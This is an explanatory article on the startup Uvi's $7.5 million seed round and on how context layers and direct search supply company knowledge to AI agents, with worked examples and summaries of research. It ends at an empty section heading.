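# Uvi's $7.5 million seed round and the problem of giving AI agents company context

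## Uvi's October 2026 funding round and the problem it addresses

Uvi is a software startup that supplies AI agents with knowledge about the company they work for. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as search or a code editor. Uvi's software gathers knowledge from a company's chat messages, project tickets, documents, code and meeting notes, stores it outside any one model, and supplies it to whichever model the company uses. On 14 October 2026, Uvi came out of stealth (a period of working without publicity) with $7.5 million in seed funding. Seed funding is usually the first sizeable sum a startup raises from professional investors, who receive a stake in return.

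Stanciuc (2026) reported the round in *Uvi raises $7.5M to give AI agents the company context they lack*, for the technology news site The Next Web. CT Innovations and Cardumen led the round, joined by Mana VC, 91 Ventures and a firm the article spells "Gaingles VC", very probably the US investment syndicate Gaingels. Uvi's two founders, chief executive Gilad Salinger and chief technology officer Dror Wolmer, plan to spend the money on a US team, sales and product development. The claims about what the product does, and how cheaply and quickly it does it, are Uvi's own.

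### The investors

CT Innovations, one of the two lead investors in Uvi, is short for Connecticut Innovations, Connecticut's venture capital arm. Hartford Business Journal's *CT Innovations posts record $66.5M in proceeds in FY 26* (2026) describes it as "quasi-public", meaning that it belongs to the state but operates with some independence from ordinary state departments. It therefore has a regional purpose as well as a financial one.

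Connecticut Innovations usually invests small amounts. In the year to June 2026, it put $59.3 million into 75 young companies and venture funds, an average of about $790,000 each, and other investors added $1.2 billion to the same deals, or roughly $20 for every dollar it invested (Connecticut Innovations, 2026). An average contribution would be about a tenth of Uvi's round. That would be low for a lead investor, who normally negotiates the terms and often puts in the largest share, so Connecticut Innovations may have invested well above its average in Uvi. Stanciuc does not say how much each of the five investors contributed to the $7.5 million.

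Gwen Cheni speaks for Connecticut Innovations in the article, where Stanciuc describes her as head of its "Venture IQ Fund". This is almost certainly the fund described on Connecticut Innovations' *AI/Q Fund* page, which lists Cheni as director and says the fund has $50 million to invest in artificial intelligence and quantum computing. Cheni came to it from the venture firms Khosla Ventures and IndieBio, after 18 years of investing in listed shares on Wall Street. The recent investments listed on the page include Bexorg, which uses AI and human brains to look for drugs for diseases of the nervous system, and Yuma Asset Management, which sells investors access to decentralised AI projects. Uvi, which sells companies software for their staff, is a more conventional business than either.

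On its application form, Connecticut Innovations requires companies from outside the state to be willing to expand or relocate there. Uvi wants to build a US team and could meet that condition by hiring in Connecticut, but Stanciuc does not say where the team will be or whether Uvi's Connecticut money came from this fund.

"Cardumen" is presumably Cardumen Capital, a venture firm with offices in Tel Aviv and Madrid. The firm began in October 2017, when the Samsung executive Gonzalo Martinez de Azagra set up the first Spain-based fund for Israeli startups, according to the archive page *Cardumen Capital* on CTech, an Israeli technology news site. In January 2024 it raised a $120 million fund for very young companies in fields such as AI and cybersecurity. It manages more than $300 million and concentrates on Israeli companies that sell technology to other businesses, according to Startupim's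 directory entry *Cardumen Capital*. Uvi closely fits that profile. The article doesn't give Uvi's home country, but Cardumen's focus and Uvi's customer list suggest Israel.

### The customers and the missing facts

Stanciuc names three users: the insurer Lemonade, the work-software firm monday.com, and Melio, a payments company that the accounting-software group Xero bought for $2.5 billion in 2025. All three have Israeli founders. These are good users for a newly announced startup to have. They are technology companies with large engineering staffs, the kind of company where people already use coding agents every day and where a wrong answer about why software behaves as it does can be expensive.

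But "used by" can mean anything from a company paying for a product across its whole workforce to one team of eight people trying it free for a month, and a startup can truthfully put both on its customer list. The article does not say what arrangement any of the three has, how long they have used Uvi, or whether the users are mainly employees who type questions or agents that draw on the store while they work. The inclusion of monday.com is also a little puzzling, because its own product, which competes with Atlassian's ticket-tracking program Jira, is not among the tools listed as connecting to Uvi. Either the list is incomplete or the installation at monday.com leaves out the product in which the company presumably plans much of its work.

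The article also doesn't give Uvi's valuation, revenue, headcount or founding date. Without the valuation, the $7.5 million could have bought a fifth of a company worth $37.5 million or a tenth of one worth $75 million, which would suggest different levels of investor confidence in Uvi. Such details often come out when a startup of this kind introduces itself. CTech, for example, reported that Modus, another young company working on business context for AI, was founded in 2026 and employs 12 people.

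Uvi has not published a price. It has published an estimate that each answer costs between $0.10 and $0.16 with its software, but customers may be charged differently, since software companies often charge by the employee or by the year.

The article's most important omission for judging the product is how Uvi works internally. Stanciuc says it reads from Slack (a workplace chat program), Jira, Confluence (Atlassian's program for shared documents), codebases, coding sessions and meeting notes, but the article does not explain what Uvi does with that material. Uvi might copy whole messages and documents into its own store, extract short statements of fact from them, or keep little more than an index that points back to the originals. If it uses a language model to extract facts, the model's mistakes would enter the store too. The choice affects how fresh the knowledge is, how much it costs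 to maintain, and what an intruder would find.

### What a new agent does not know

A language model gets its information from the text it was trained on, most of it public, and the text it receives when someone uses it. A company's internal messages, tickets and meeting notes are normally in neither. When an employee starts a new session with an agent, the agent can write competent code or draft a contract, but it has no record that the company dropped a supplier in March, or why it did.

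AI models lack a company's private knowledge, meaning the decisions, reasons and habits that its people share among themselves and seldom write up in one place. Uvi makes a broader claim, as Stanciuc reports it, that each agent a company uses begins without any knowledge of that company. Taken literally, this is an overstatement. Lemonade and monday.com are listed companies with public filings, websites and help pages, and a model may well have learned a good deal about them from these. Many agent products can also carry notes from one session to the next, or read a file of standing instructions at the start.

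The article's example is a decision that begins in a Slack thread, moves to a Jira ticket and ends in code. To illustrate with invented details, suppose a payments company learns that a partner bank charges a fee for every failed transfer after the third attempt. Two engineers and a finance manager agree in Slack that the software should give up after three tries. One of them opens a Jira ticket that reads "limit retries to 3", and a week later the limit is in the code. Six months later, somebody asks an agent to increase the share of transfers that succeed. The agent finds the limit in the code and raises it to ten, which looks like an obvious improvement. The ticket would not have helped much, because it records the decision but not the fee. The reason is only in the Slack thread, which the code doesn't link to.

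Someone who had been in the thread would probably have objected. A general-purpose AI lacks this sort of knowledge and "starts from zero" in a company full of local workarounds and unwritten procedures, according to *Partnering with Edra*, in which the venture firm Sequoia Capital explains its investment in Edra, a startup with a similar aim to Uvi's. Another startup gives the same diagnosis on MIT CSAIL's page *Sovara Labs* but offers a different remedy, software that detects when an agent lacks some piece of knowledge and asks a human colleague. Everyone quoted here has something to sell, but the diagnosis is hard to dispute because it follows from how the models work.

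The context window limits how much company information an agent can be given. It is the amount of text that a model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has opened. Developers measure the window in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. In English, a thousand tokens come to about 750 words. AI developers also bill for the use of their models by the token, so an agent that reads more costs more.

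A context window of a million tokens, which several leading models offer, holds around 750,000 words. If 500 employees each write 1,000 words a day in chat, tickets and documents, they fill that window in about a day and a half. The reason for the three-retry limit dates from six months earlier, and the window can't hold everything written since then, so a person or a program has to choose what the model reads.

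This selection is called retrieval, which means finding relevant stored text and placing it in the context window before the model answers. The search may match words, or it may compare passages by meaning, using a second model that turns each passage into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Either method can miss relevant text. If the people in the Slack thread wrote about "the bank's penalty" and never used the word "retry", a search for "retry limit" may well miss the one message that matters.

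An AI agent, or a separate store of company knowledge, needs a connector to read from a workplace tool such as Slack or Jira. The connector is software that logs in to the tool, passes on the request and returns the result in a form the model can use. Each combination of AI product and tool used to need its own connector. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI developer Anthropic published in November 2024, reduces this work by giving both sides a common format for requests and replies. Linking ten AI products to twenty tools would take 200 separate connections, but with the standard each product and each tool needs to support the format only once, which makes 30 implementations. A company can now let its agents read Slack without a product like Uvi's, so Uvi has to offer more than the connection.

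Access rights, the rules in each tool that determine which employees can read which items, complicate this. A private Slack channel is open only to its members, and a Confluence page about salaries may be open to six people. Software that gathers text from many tools has to follow the current access rights each time it answers, even if the person asking has changed jobs since the software read the text. According to Uvi, employees see only information they already have access to, and each answer comes with its original source. The source would help in the retry example, since an engineer who doubted the answer could open the thread and read what the finance manager wrote.

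Cheni told The Next Web that every enterprise Connecticut Innovations talks to has spent "a year and a real budget" trying to put these pieces together itself, and that most remain "very far away". This is thin evidence. Cheni runs a fund at one of Uvi's lead investors, companies that talk to a venture fund about a problem are likely to be the ones that have it, and the remark includes neither the number of companies nor a description of what they built.

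Neo4j's report *Data isn't enough* points in a similar direction, although Neo4j also has an interest in the problem because it sells databases for linked information. MIT Technology Review Insights surveyed 300 senior executives for the report and found that only 34% of AI agent projects reach production, meaning regular use in the business. The figure is 61% among the most successful companies, which Neo4j attributes to their "stronger knowledge capabilities". The low overall rate is believable, but agent projects fail for many reasons, including cost, security and lack of use. Companies that keep their knowledge in good order may also simply be better run, and so would get more projects into production even without a special system for supplying context.

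Companies that had spent the year Cheni mentions on the problem by October 2026 started in 2025, with weaker models and fewer ready-made connectors than are available now. Their difficulties are a fair sign that demand exists, but weaker evidence that a company starting today, with a current model and direct access to its own tools, would get stuck in the same place.

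## The case for a separate store of company knowledge

Uvi connects a company's scattered records before anyone asks a question about them. Software that does this is called a context layer. It keeps the company's private knowledge, or company context, in a separate store that any agent can use. In the retry example, a Slack thread, a Jira ticket and a line of code all belong to the same decision. An agent that searches the tools directly has to rediscover this each time the question comes up, and may miss the thread in one search after finding it in another. A context layer makes the connection once, saves it and gives the same result to every agent.

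*Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok and colleagues, 2026) describes a store of this kind at Sola Security, a company in Tel Aviv, with each layer "derived once and read many times". Preparing the store takes work, but each question then takes less, and two analysts who ask the same question get the same answer. In Sola's test on 28 investigations of a live cloud system, its store scored 0.549 for coverage. Two general coding agents with read access to the same system, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, scored 0.340 and 0.281. Sola was testing its own product, however, and the test used machine settings, which are much easier to collect than human decisions.

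OpenAI has built something similar for its own staff, an agent that answers questions about company data. Every day Codex reads the code behind important data tables, works out what each table contains and who owns it, and saves the result for the agent to look up later, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*. The agent also draws on knowledge from Slack, Google Docs and Notion. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* compares the agent with and without its memory on one question, about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator. The agent took 1 minute 22 seconds with memory and was still working after more than 22 minutes without it. OpenAI chose the question, but the gap is plausible because, with memory, the agent could look up which tables to use. The agent is better evidence for having a store than for buying one from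 Uvi, since two engineers built it in-house.

A shared store also keeps agents consistent with one another. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) considers a large company with thousands of agents, each with its own instructions and its own copy of the rules. Suppose such a company lets its agents accept invoices that differ from the order by up to €250, then lowers the limit to €100. Someone would have to find and correct every agent that handles invoices, whereas a shared store would require changing only one record.

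The case for a separate store depends on how often people ask it questions. A company that connects ten years of chat but only asks about 1% of it has paid to process a lot of material it doesn't use. Uvi's case is therefore strongest for companies where many agents repeatedly need the same knowledge, which probably fits large engineering teams better than a law firm with 30 staff.

### What Uvi says its customers gain

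According to Stanciuc, Uvi's main claim is that agents can understand what a company decided and why. The reason matters because it shows when a decision no longer applies. If the bank in the retry example drops its fee, the three-retry limit is no longer needed, and an agent that knows about the fee can suggest removing it. Without knowing the reason, the agent can only keep following the limit or take the risk of ignoring it.

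Uvi also attaches the original source to each answer. In *The Brains of the Operation*, Pike recommends that any company building such a store do this and prefer attributed quotes to paraphrases, because each rewriting tends to lose something. A context layer may rewrite a conversation twice, first into a stored record and then into an answer. The attached source lets a reader go back to the original. It is less useful when an agent works overnight with nobody watching, unless the agent opens the source itself.

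Uvi's last claim is that companies can change models without each new model having to relearn the business, because the knowledge is stored outside the models. This is technically sound. Several designs separate the store from the model that answers questions. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) describes one such design, in which the store is built from conversation transcripts and the model is replaceable. Atlassian likewise opens its graph of company work to Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, which come from three different developers.

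But portability is an advantage only over knowledge that an AI developer keeps inside its own product. A company whose agents search Slack and Jira directly can change models just as freely, because its records stay in those tools. Uvi's customers also become dependent on Uvi rather than on an AI developer, and Stanciuc doesn't report whether they can take their connected records with them when they leave.

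### From a Slack thread to an answer

Uvi hasn't disclosed its design, so much of the mechanism below is inferred from comparable systems. The table shows which steps Uvi has described.

| Step | What Uvi told The Next Web |
|---|---|
| Read the sources | It links to Slack, Jira, Confluence, codebases, coding sessions and meeting notes |
| Match different names for one person, project or feature | Nothing |
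| Extract decisions and reasons | Agents can understand both; no method given |
| Link the records | The software connects them; a graph with dates is an inference |
| Mark superseded decisions | Nothing |
| Find the records that bear on a question | Nothing |
| Apply access rights | Employees see only what they already can; no method given |
| Return a short passage with sources | Each answer includes its source; the short passage is an inference |

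This invented example follows one decision through all eight steps. Harrow, an online shop, takes card payments through a provider called Tidemark. In January 2026 it writes a plan in Confluence to move payments for UK orders to a cheaper provider, Paylark, in April after a trial. On 3 March Dana Levi, who runs payments, writes in the Slack channel #payments that "PL" has held test refunds for nine days and that the support team can't accept this. Omar Haddad from finance replies that they should stay with Tidemark, and Levi agrees. On 5 March Levi opens Jira ticket PAY-212, "Remove PL from checkout". On 9 March a user named dlevi commits a change to the code (saves it to the shared version) with the note "PAY-212: remove adapter", but nobody updates the Confluence page.

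In September, Noa Stern, a new engineer, asks a coding agent to reduce payment fees. The agent finds that Paylark charges less than Tidemark and asks the context layer why Harrow doesn't use Paylark.

#### Reading and matching

The context layer has been reading Harrow's tools through connectors since before the thread began. Besides the text, it needs the author, the time, a link to the original and the list of people who may read it. It also has to keep the thread together, because a reply of "agreed" means nothing alone. Long documents usually need to be split into chunks. In one of the setups that Kirchdorfer and colleagues tested, chunks were about 600 characters long and overlapped by 100 characters, which makes a cut less likely to destroy the meaning of a sentence.

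Coding sessions are the least familiar source on Uvi's list. *Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes how some teams at the German software company SAP collect knowledge from them. The coding assistant keeps notes in a small set of files. When it finishes a task, a script compares the notes with an earlier copy and asks the developer for permission to share what has changed. A model then rewrites the change as a question and an answer, and further checks screen for passwords, personal data and duplicates. By 22 July 2026 the developers had contributed 900 lessons, of which 483 produced at least one stored item. Preliminary reviews suggested that nearly all the rejected lessons repeated something already known. SAP has yet to measure whether the 1,144 stored items help anyone write better code, and the system collects only what the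 assistant writes in its notes. Uvi hasn't said whether it asks developers before it reads their sessions.

At Harrow, the context layer now has to identify "Dana Levi" and "dlevi" as one person and "PL" as Paylark. *Agentic Context Management* (Dadhich, 2026) gives the example of a store that holds "Sarah", "Sarah Chen" and "SC" as three unrelated names, so a search finds only part of what Sarah did. Dadhich works for Maximem, which sells a context layer. A shared email address will settle most such cases for employees. Projects and documents are harder to match, because one team may call a document a "PR FAQ" while another calls it a "6-pager".

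The evidence that two names match can arrive months after the system first reads one of them, as *Time and Space* (2026) notes in its work on personal assistants. If "PL" first appears in February and nobody writes "Paylark (PL)" until May, the store has to go back and join the two. It also has to avoid joining different things. If "PL" at Harrow also stands for "product lead", a careless match could record that Harrow removed its product lead from checkout. Such mistakes spread to everything built on them. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) finds that many errors in graph-based memories now come from this early step of identifying people and things, and fewer from the search that follows.

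#### Extracting the decision

A language model reads the thread and reduces it to a decision record, a stored account of what people decided, who decided it, when and why, with a link to the source:

| Field | Decision 41 |
|---|---|
| Decision | Stop using Paylark; keep Tidemark |
| Reason | Paylark held test refunds for nine days |
| Decided by | Dana Levi and Omar Haddad |
| Decided on | 3 March 2026 |
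| Stored on | 4 March 2026 |
| Source | Slack, #payments, thread of 3 March |
| Readers | Members of #payments |

The model has to be both selective and exact. An audit that Dadhich cites found 10,134 entries in one agent's memory after 32 days, of which 38 were usable. Leaving out details is also harmful, because if the record contained only "the team discussed refunds", no later search could recover the nine days.

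Yavin and colleagues store each distinct meaning once and attach every source that supports it. If Harrow's meeting notes for 4 March repeat the complaint about refunds, their method adds the notes to Decision 41 as a second source instead of creating a new record. If someone then deleted the Slack thread, the decision would remain, supported by the notes.

They tested their extraction on six documents containing 1,355 claims. It recovered 80% of the claims, and only 0.5% of what it stored had no support in the source. Most of the errors were omissions, which are safer than unsupported claims but still a problem here, because the missing fifth could include the reason for a decision. Several language models had drawn up the list of claims, so the 80% figure doesn't account for any that all of them overlooked. The documents were policies, security controls and test reports, which spell out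 what their authors mean. Harrow's thread, by contrast, consists of three short remarks and an abbreviation, and Dadhich warns that most decisions are never written down.

#### Linking the records

The store now connects Decision 41 to everything else about Paylark. Many comparable systems use a knowledge graph, a network in which each point is a person, thing or event and each link is a stated relationship. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the basic unit as a triple: one item, a relation, and another item. Harrow's graph would include these:

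| Item | Relation | Item | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 41 | rejects | Paylark | Text of the thread |
| Commit 8f3c2a | belongs to | Ticket PAY-212 | Ticket number in the commit note |
| Ticket PAY-212 | carries out | Decision 41 | Same person, same product, two days apart |
| Decision 41 | replaces | January payments plan | Later date, same subject |

Some of the links are much more reliable than others. Anyone can verify that the commit belongs to the ticket, because the commit note contains the ticket number. The link between the ticket and the thread is an educated guess, since neither mentions the other. That link is one of the weakest in the example but also the most valuable, because it connects the code to the reason for it. A careful design would store each link with the basis for it.

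Dates need similar care. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026), a survey, separates the time when something happened from the time when the system recorded it. For Decision 41 these are 3 and 4 March. The gap would be much larger if Harrow had bought its context layer in June and loaded two years of old messages. *ElephantBroker* (2026) describes a system that marks an old fact as expired from the moment it takes in the new one. With Harrow's old messages, that rule would list the January plan as current until June, three months after Levi and Haddad dropped it.

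#### Marking what is out of date

Most of these designs mark old information instead of deleting it. The system in *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) marks contradicted facts invalid but never deletes them, which preserves the history. *SodaMem* (2026) uses different types of link to show whether a fact supersedes, contradicts or updates another. Harrow benefits from keeping the January plan because somebody may later ask why the code ever contained a Paylark adapter.

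The hard part is deciding that the Slack thread overrides the plan. Yavin and colleagues' system replaces an old claim with a new one only if both come from the same source. When different sources disagree, the system keeps both claims and shows the agent the conflict. Under that rule, it would keep both Harrow's Confluence plan and Slack thread, and the agent would have to choose between them.

This caution makes sense for security, where a casual remark in chat shouldn't cancel a signed policy. Yavin and colleagues also weight each kind of source, adjusting for the speaker's seniority and first-hand knowledge. But a company's decisions often move between tools, as in Uvi's own example of Slack, Jira and code. Uvi therefore faces the difficult task every day of deciding when a statement in one tool replaces a decision recorded in another, and its method would be one of the more useful things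 it could publish. In the rest of the Harrow example, the system uses the later date, Levi's role and the matching code change to conclude that the thread replaced the plan.

#### Finding the answer

In September the agent's question reaches the store: why doesn't Harrow use Paylark? A keyword search finds records that contain the name. A search by meaning compares the lists of numbers, called embeddings, that stand for the question and for each record. It scores each pair by cosine similarity, which measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

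similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose the question has the embedding (0.8, 0.5, 0.2), the refund thread (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and a notice about office holidays (0.1, 0.2, 0.9). The thread scores 0.98 and the notice 0.40, so the thread ranks higher. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more.

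Dadhich compared keyword search with embedding search on five collections of 10,000 documents. Each question scored 1 if the right document came first, a half if it came second, and so on, and Dadhich averaged the scores over 1,000 questions per collection. For finding code from a plain description, embeddings scored 0.91 and keywords 0.29. For science questions full of exact terms, keywords scored 0.81 and embeddings 0.61. The test was small and used only one program of each kind, but the pattern makes sense. Harrow needs keyword search to find "PAY-212" and embedding search when a colleague asks about "that provider with the slow refunds".

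A graph adds a way to find records that don't resemble the question in wording or meaning. The system starts from the items the question names and follows their links. Paylark is linked to Decision 41, which is linked to the ticket, which is linked to the commit, whose note mentions neither Paylark nor refunds. Graphiti, a widely used graph memory, combines all three methods, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*.

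The context layer has to apply access rights before it sends anything to the agent. Stern belongs to #payments, so the agent can receive the whole record. If the channel were private and Stern were not a member, the store would have to withhold Decision 41 as well as the thread, because the record summarizes the thread. Stern could still learn from the ticket that Levi removed Paylark, but not why.

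The agent then receives a passage like this one:

> Harrow's checkout stopped using Paylark on 9 March 2026. On 3 March, Dana Levi and Omar Haddad decided to keep Tidemark because Paylark had held test refunds for nine days. Levi removed Paylark from the code under ticket PAY-212. The January payments plan in Confluence still names Paylark but is out of date.
>
> Sources: Slack, #payments, 3 March; Jira, PAY-212; commit 8f3c2a; Confluence, "Payments plan 2026".

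That is about 70 words, and it changes what the agent should do. Moving to Paylark would lower the fees but might bring back the slow refunds. Six months have passed, so the agent should next check how long Paylark holds refunds now.

### A working system at Level Agency

Karl Chaker and Matthieu Hakim, two students on MIT's master's course in business analytics, built a context layer for Level Agency, a remote marketing firm with 250 staff and more than 180 clients. The system is in daily use. Their poster, *Architecting the Enterprise Brain* (MIT Sloan, 2026), covers many of the steps that Uvi hasn't described.

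Level's knowledge sat in six unconnected tools. The store holds 9,934 meetings from Zoom, 384,295 Slack messages, 488 client documents from Google Drive and 1,795 cards from Guru, an internal reference tool. Client and contact records from HubSpot and Airtable provide the names that everything else is linked to. The resulting graph has 816,167 items and 2.7 million links, so the average item connects to six or seven others. Each person appears only once, whichever tools they use, and the system updates the graph daily.

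Employees ask Claude questions, which it passes to a retrieval agent with 15 tools. If an employee asks what Level told a client about pricing last week, the agent first follows the graph from the client to that client's meetings, then searches only those transcripts by meaning. A marketing agency discusses pricing with nearly every client, so a search of all 9,934 meetings would return many similar conversations with other clients. The employee gets an answer in about a minute, with a link to the source of every claim. The server adds access rules to each database query, so the language model never decides who can see what.

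Chaker and Hakim tested the system on 162 real questions from staff and had a language model judge the answers. Accuracy ranged from 80.8% to 93.8% depending on the source, against a target of 70%. That is respectable for a store made largely of chat and meeting transcripts, though nearly one in five answers was wrong on the weakest source. The poster has no accuracy figure for Claude searching the same tools through ordinary connectors, so it can't show that the graph gives better answers. It does show that the graph used a little over a quarter as many tokens. The poster also projects savings of 15,000 hours a year, or 60 hours per employee.

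Level's system also leaves out Uvi's most ambitious feature. It stores passages of conversation attached to clients, people and meetings, but the poster describes no step that extracts decisions with their reasons or marks them as superseded. Its example answer, that Level agreed on 22 July to hold advertising costs per click flat, reports what people decided, which may be enough for many everyday questions. The project is also a counterexample to Cheni's remark that most enterprises remain very far from building this themselves, although Level is much smaller than the companies Cheni probably meant.

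### Stores built from official processes

A company can also build its store from descriptions of how work is supposed to happen. Many large companies already have these in Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN), a standard way to draw a process as activities, decision points and participants. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Process Memory" for the knowledge that builds up in a collection of these diagrams, including variants and old versions that remain informative after the company replaces the software they describe. Three of the researchers work for Semtation, which sells a tool for drawing these diagrams.

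An agent that plans to change Harrow's payment provider needs the information in both a process diagram and the Slack thread. The diagram might show that finance must approve any change of provider and that refunds over £500 need a second signature, but it wouldn't mention that Paylark had been slow in March. The Slack thread records that complaint, but a reader couldn't tell from it whether Levi and Haddad had the authority to settle the matter.

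Official descriptions suit software well because somebody has already chosen the terms, put the steps in order and, ideally, removed the contradictions. Software can even run a BPMN diagram directly, so that the diagram determines which step comes next and the agent handles only the steps that need judgement. But people have to draw the diagrams and keep them current, and Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the agent's context depends on how complete the models are. They have not yet evaluated their system at scale. Uvi mostly uses things employees already write for their work, which avoids this extra effort but means Uvi has to deal with abbreviations and half-finished arguments.

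Kirchdorfer and colleagues, who work for SAP's process-software business, tested a store built from official documents. They wrote nine documents for an imaginary company and hid 11 purchasing rules in them. A model turned the documents into records, each with when a rule applies, the action it requires and its purpose. An agent using either GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 then handled ten purchase requests, four times each. It made the right decision in 30% of cases with no access to the rules. Ordinary retrieval of document chunks raised this to 70% with GPT-4.1 and 80% with Claude, and the store raised it to 88% and 95%.

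Much of the difference came from one failure. An employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost centre, the budget that would pay for them. The company required a cost centre for every purchase, but the rule was in a finance policy that didn't resemble a request for notebooks, so ordinary retrieval missed it and the agent placed the order. The store found it because the rule's record applied to all purchases. The store's mistakes came mainly from a record that the model had made too broad, so the agent refused purchases that the company allowed.

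The test used only ten requests, so the store's lead over ordinary retrieval amounts to one or two requests. The result also applies only partly to Uvi, because policies state their rules and purposes openly and Slack threads seldom do. Kirchdorfer and colleagues deliberately left out the simplest alternative, letting the agent open the documents itself. They considered that unrealistic in a large company, but the agent could have read all nine documents in their test.

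## The case for letting agents search company tools directly

A company can also have its agent search Slack, Jira and the code directly when it gets a question, without preparing a store of material beforehand. Direct search requires only a capable model, a connector for each tool and a login for the agent. The case for it is that a good model can do a context layer's work while answering, for the handful of records that matter.

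### How the search works

Suppose Harrow has no context layer when Noa Stern asks a coding agent to reduce payment fees. The agent sees that Paylark is cheaper than Tidemark and needs to find out why Harrow doesn't use it. It searches Slack for "Paylark" and opens a short thread from April, in which someone in support asks whether Paylark is still coming and Dana Levi replies "no, see PAY-212". The agent looks up PAY-212 in Jira and finds a ticket that reads "Remove PL from checkout". It then searches the code history for the ticket number and finds the commit of 9 March.

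The agent now has to judge whether it has enough information. It has found what happened but not why, so it should keep searching. It takes the date and the abbreviation "PL" from the ticket, searches Slack again for that abbreviation in the first days of March, and finds the #payments thread about refunds that took nine days. It reads the whole thread, checks for anything newer, and answers with links to its sources.

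In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, software searches once and the model answers from the results. One search for "Paylark" would have missed the reason, because the thread that explains it refers to Paylark only as "PL". But the agent was also lucky that Levi had replied in April. Without that reply, it would have had to start from the code history, and a less persistent agent might have stopped at the January plan in Confluence and recommended Paylark.

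*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop of this kind that Microsoft has tried on company documents. The model can search with up to five wordings at once, look for a phrase inside one document, open up to 1,800 lines of it, or summarize its findings to free space in the context window. After 15 rounds, it must answer with what it has found.

They tested the loop on 861 questions from online forums, using a collection of 5,650 long web pages, and measured the share of the needed pages that each system ranked first. A single search with Microsoft's engine scored 8.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49.6% when it ran the loop with the same engine, using 2.6 times as many tokens. Microsoft designed the engine for speed and scale, which made it a weak baseline. The best embedding model in the comparison was a fairer one, and it scored 27.8% with one search, still well below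 the loop.

### What a company gains

Direct search uses current data. If Levi reverses the Paylark decision at 10:00 a.m., an agent that searches at 10:05 can find the new message. Level Agency's graph, which updates daily, might not have it until the next day. Code indexes have the same weakness. OpenMC, an open-source particle simulation program, offers coding agents an index for searching code by meaning, and its documentation recommends rebuilding the index after every download of new code. However, direct search can also find outdated documents. The January plan is still in Confluence, and the agent has to notice that it is out of date each time the question comes up.

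The company's records also stay where they are. Harrow doesn't have to give years of chat to a young supplier, check that supplier's security, or get the data back when the contract ends. The model's developer still receives every passage the agent reads, as it would with a context layer.

Each tool can apply its own access rights. If the agent logs in to Slack as Stern, Slack returns only what Stern can currently open, even if Stern changed teams that morning. A company loses this advantage if it gives the agent a shared account with wide access, which is easier to set up.

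There is no graph to maintain either, so nobody has to settle in advance whether "PL" means Paylark or product lead. Anthropic seems to have chosen direct search for Claude Code partly because it is simpler. According to the tool's creator, Boris Cherny, early versions used a local database to search code by meaning, but searching repeatedly was simpler and worked better. His account comes second-hand from a talk by Kuba Rogut on AI Engineer's site (2026), but Rogut works for turbopuffer, which sells search databases, and had little reason to overstate the merits of direct search.

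Finally, direct search improves when the model does. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a Slack workspace where people and AI agents had carried out research projects together. The workspace held about 3,000 messages in 15 channels, with links to 14 code repositories and nine Google Docs. Agents searched all of it live for answers to 140 questions, some of which had none. Running in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.7 scored 56.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 72.7%, and nobody had to rebuild anything between models. The best of 33 combinations of model and software, Google's Gemini 4 Argon in Antigravity, scored 80.3%. Three researchers who could use AI tools averaged 84.5%.

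A context layer also benefits from better models, because they extract decisions more accurately, but its old records keep the old model's mistakes unless the supplier reprocesses them. A bigger reason to doubt this result is that the workspace is small. Its Slack messages total 790,000 tokens, which would fit into a one-million-token context window. Level Agency has more than a hundred times as many messages.

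### Keyword search against prepared indexes

Much of the research addresses a narrower question, whether an agent does better with plain keyword search or an index of embeddings. The usual keyword tool is grep, a command that prints every line containing a given piece of text.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 830 difficult research questions, with about 100,000 web documents to search. It answered 69.0% correctly with an embedding index and 80.0% with grep and a few other commands for reading files, which also cost less. Of the 176 questions that only the grep agent answered correctly, there were 142 where the index had given the other agent at least one of the documents it needed. The grep agent made better use of what it found, because it could search inside a document for an exact name and use the next clue in another search.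 *GrepSeek* (2026) describes a model trained to search this way, which had the best overall score across eight sets of questions and led on five of them.

Embeddings have looked much better than keywords for searching code, as they did in Dadhich's comparison. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute much of that lead to how researchers set up their tests. They took 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python projects and tested how well each method found the files the programmers had edited. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the right files appear near the top of the first ten results. On one set of 472 descriptions, embeddings scored 0.53. Keyword search scored 0.41 on files cut into short chunks, which suit embeddings, but 0.50 on whole files. It rose to 0.61 when a language model first added likely function and file names to the query.

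An agent adds such words itself as it searches, which may explain why the choice of search tool made little difference in another of their tests. On 96 tasks, the share in which an agent edited exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points between grep, a keyword index and an embedding index. On 30 of the tasks, that share ranged from 3% to 30% depending on the model and its set-up. A company that already has connectors would probably gain more from a better model than from a better code index.

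Keyword search is also fast. *Better Call Grep* (2026) reports that searches with model-written grep commands took less than 0.02 seconds on average and beat the comparison methods at helping a model complete code. But the two kinds of search find different things, and Xue and colleagues got their best results by combining them.

These results are evidence against the simplest kind of store, an index of text chunks. They are less relevant to Uvi, which claims to connect decisions across tools, because none of the tests compared grep with a store of decision records.

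### Where direct search should fail

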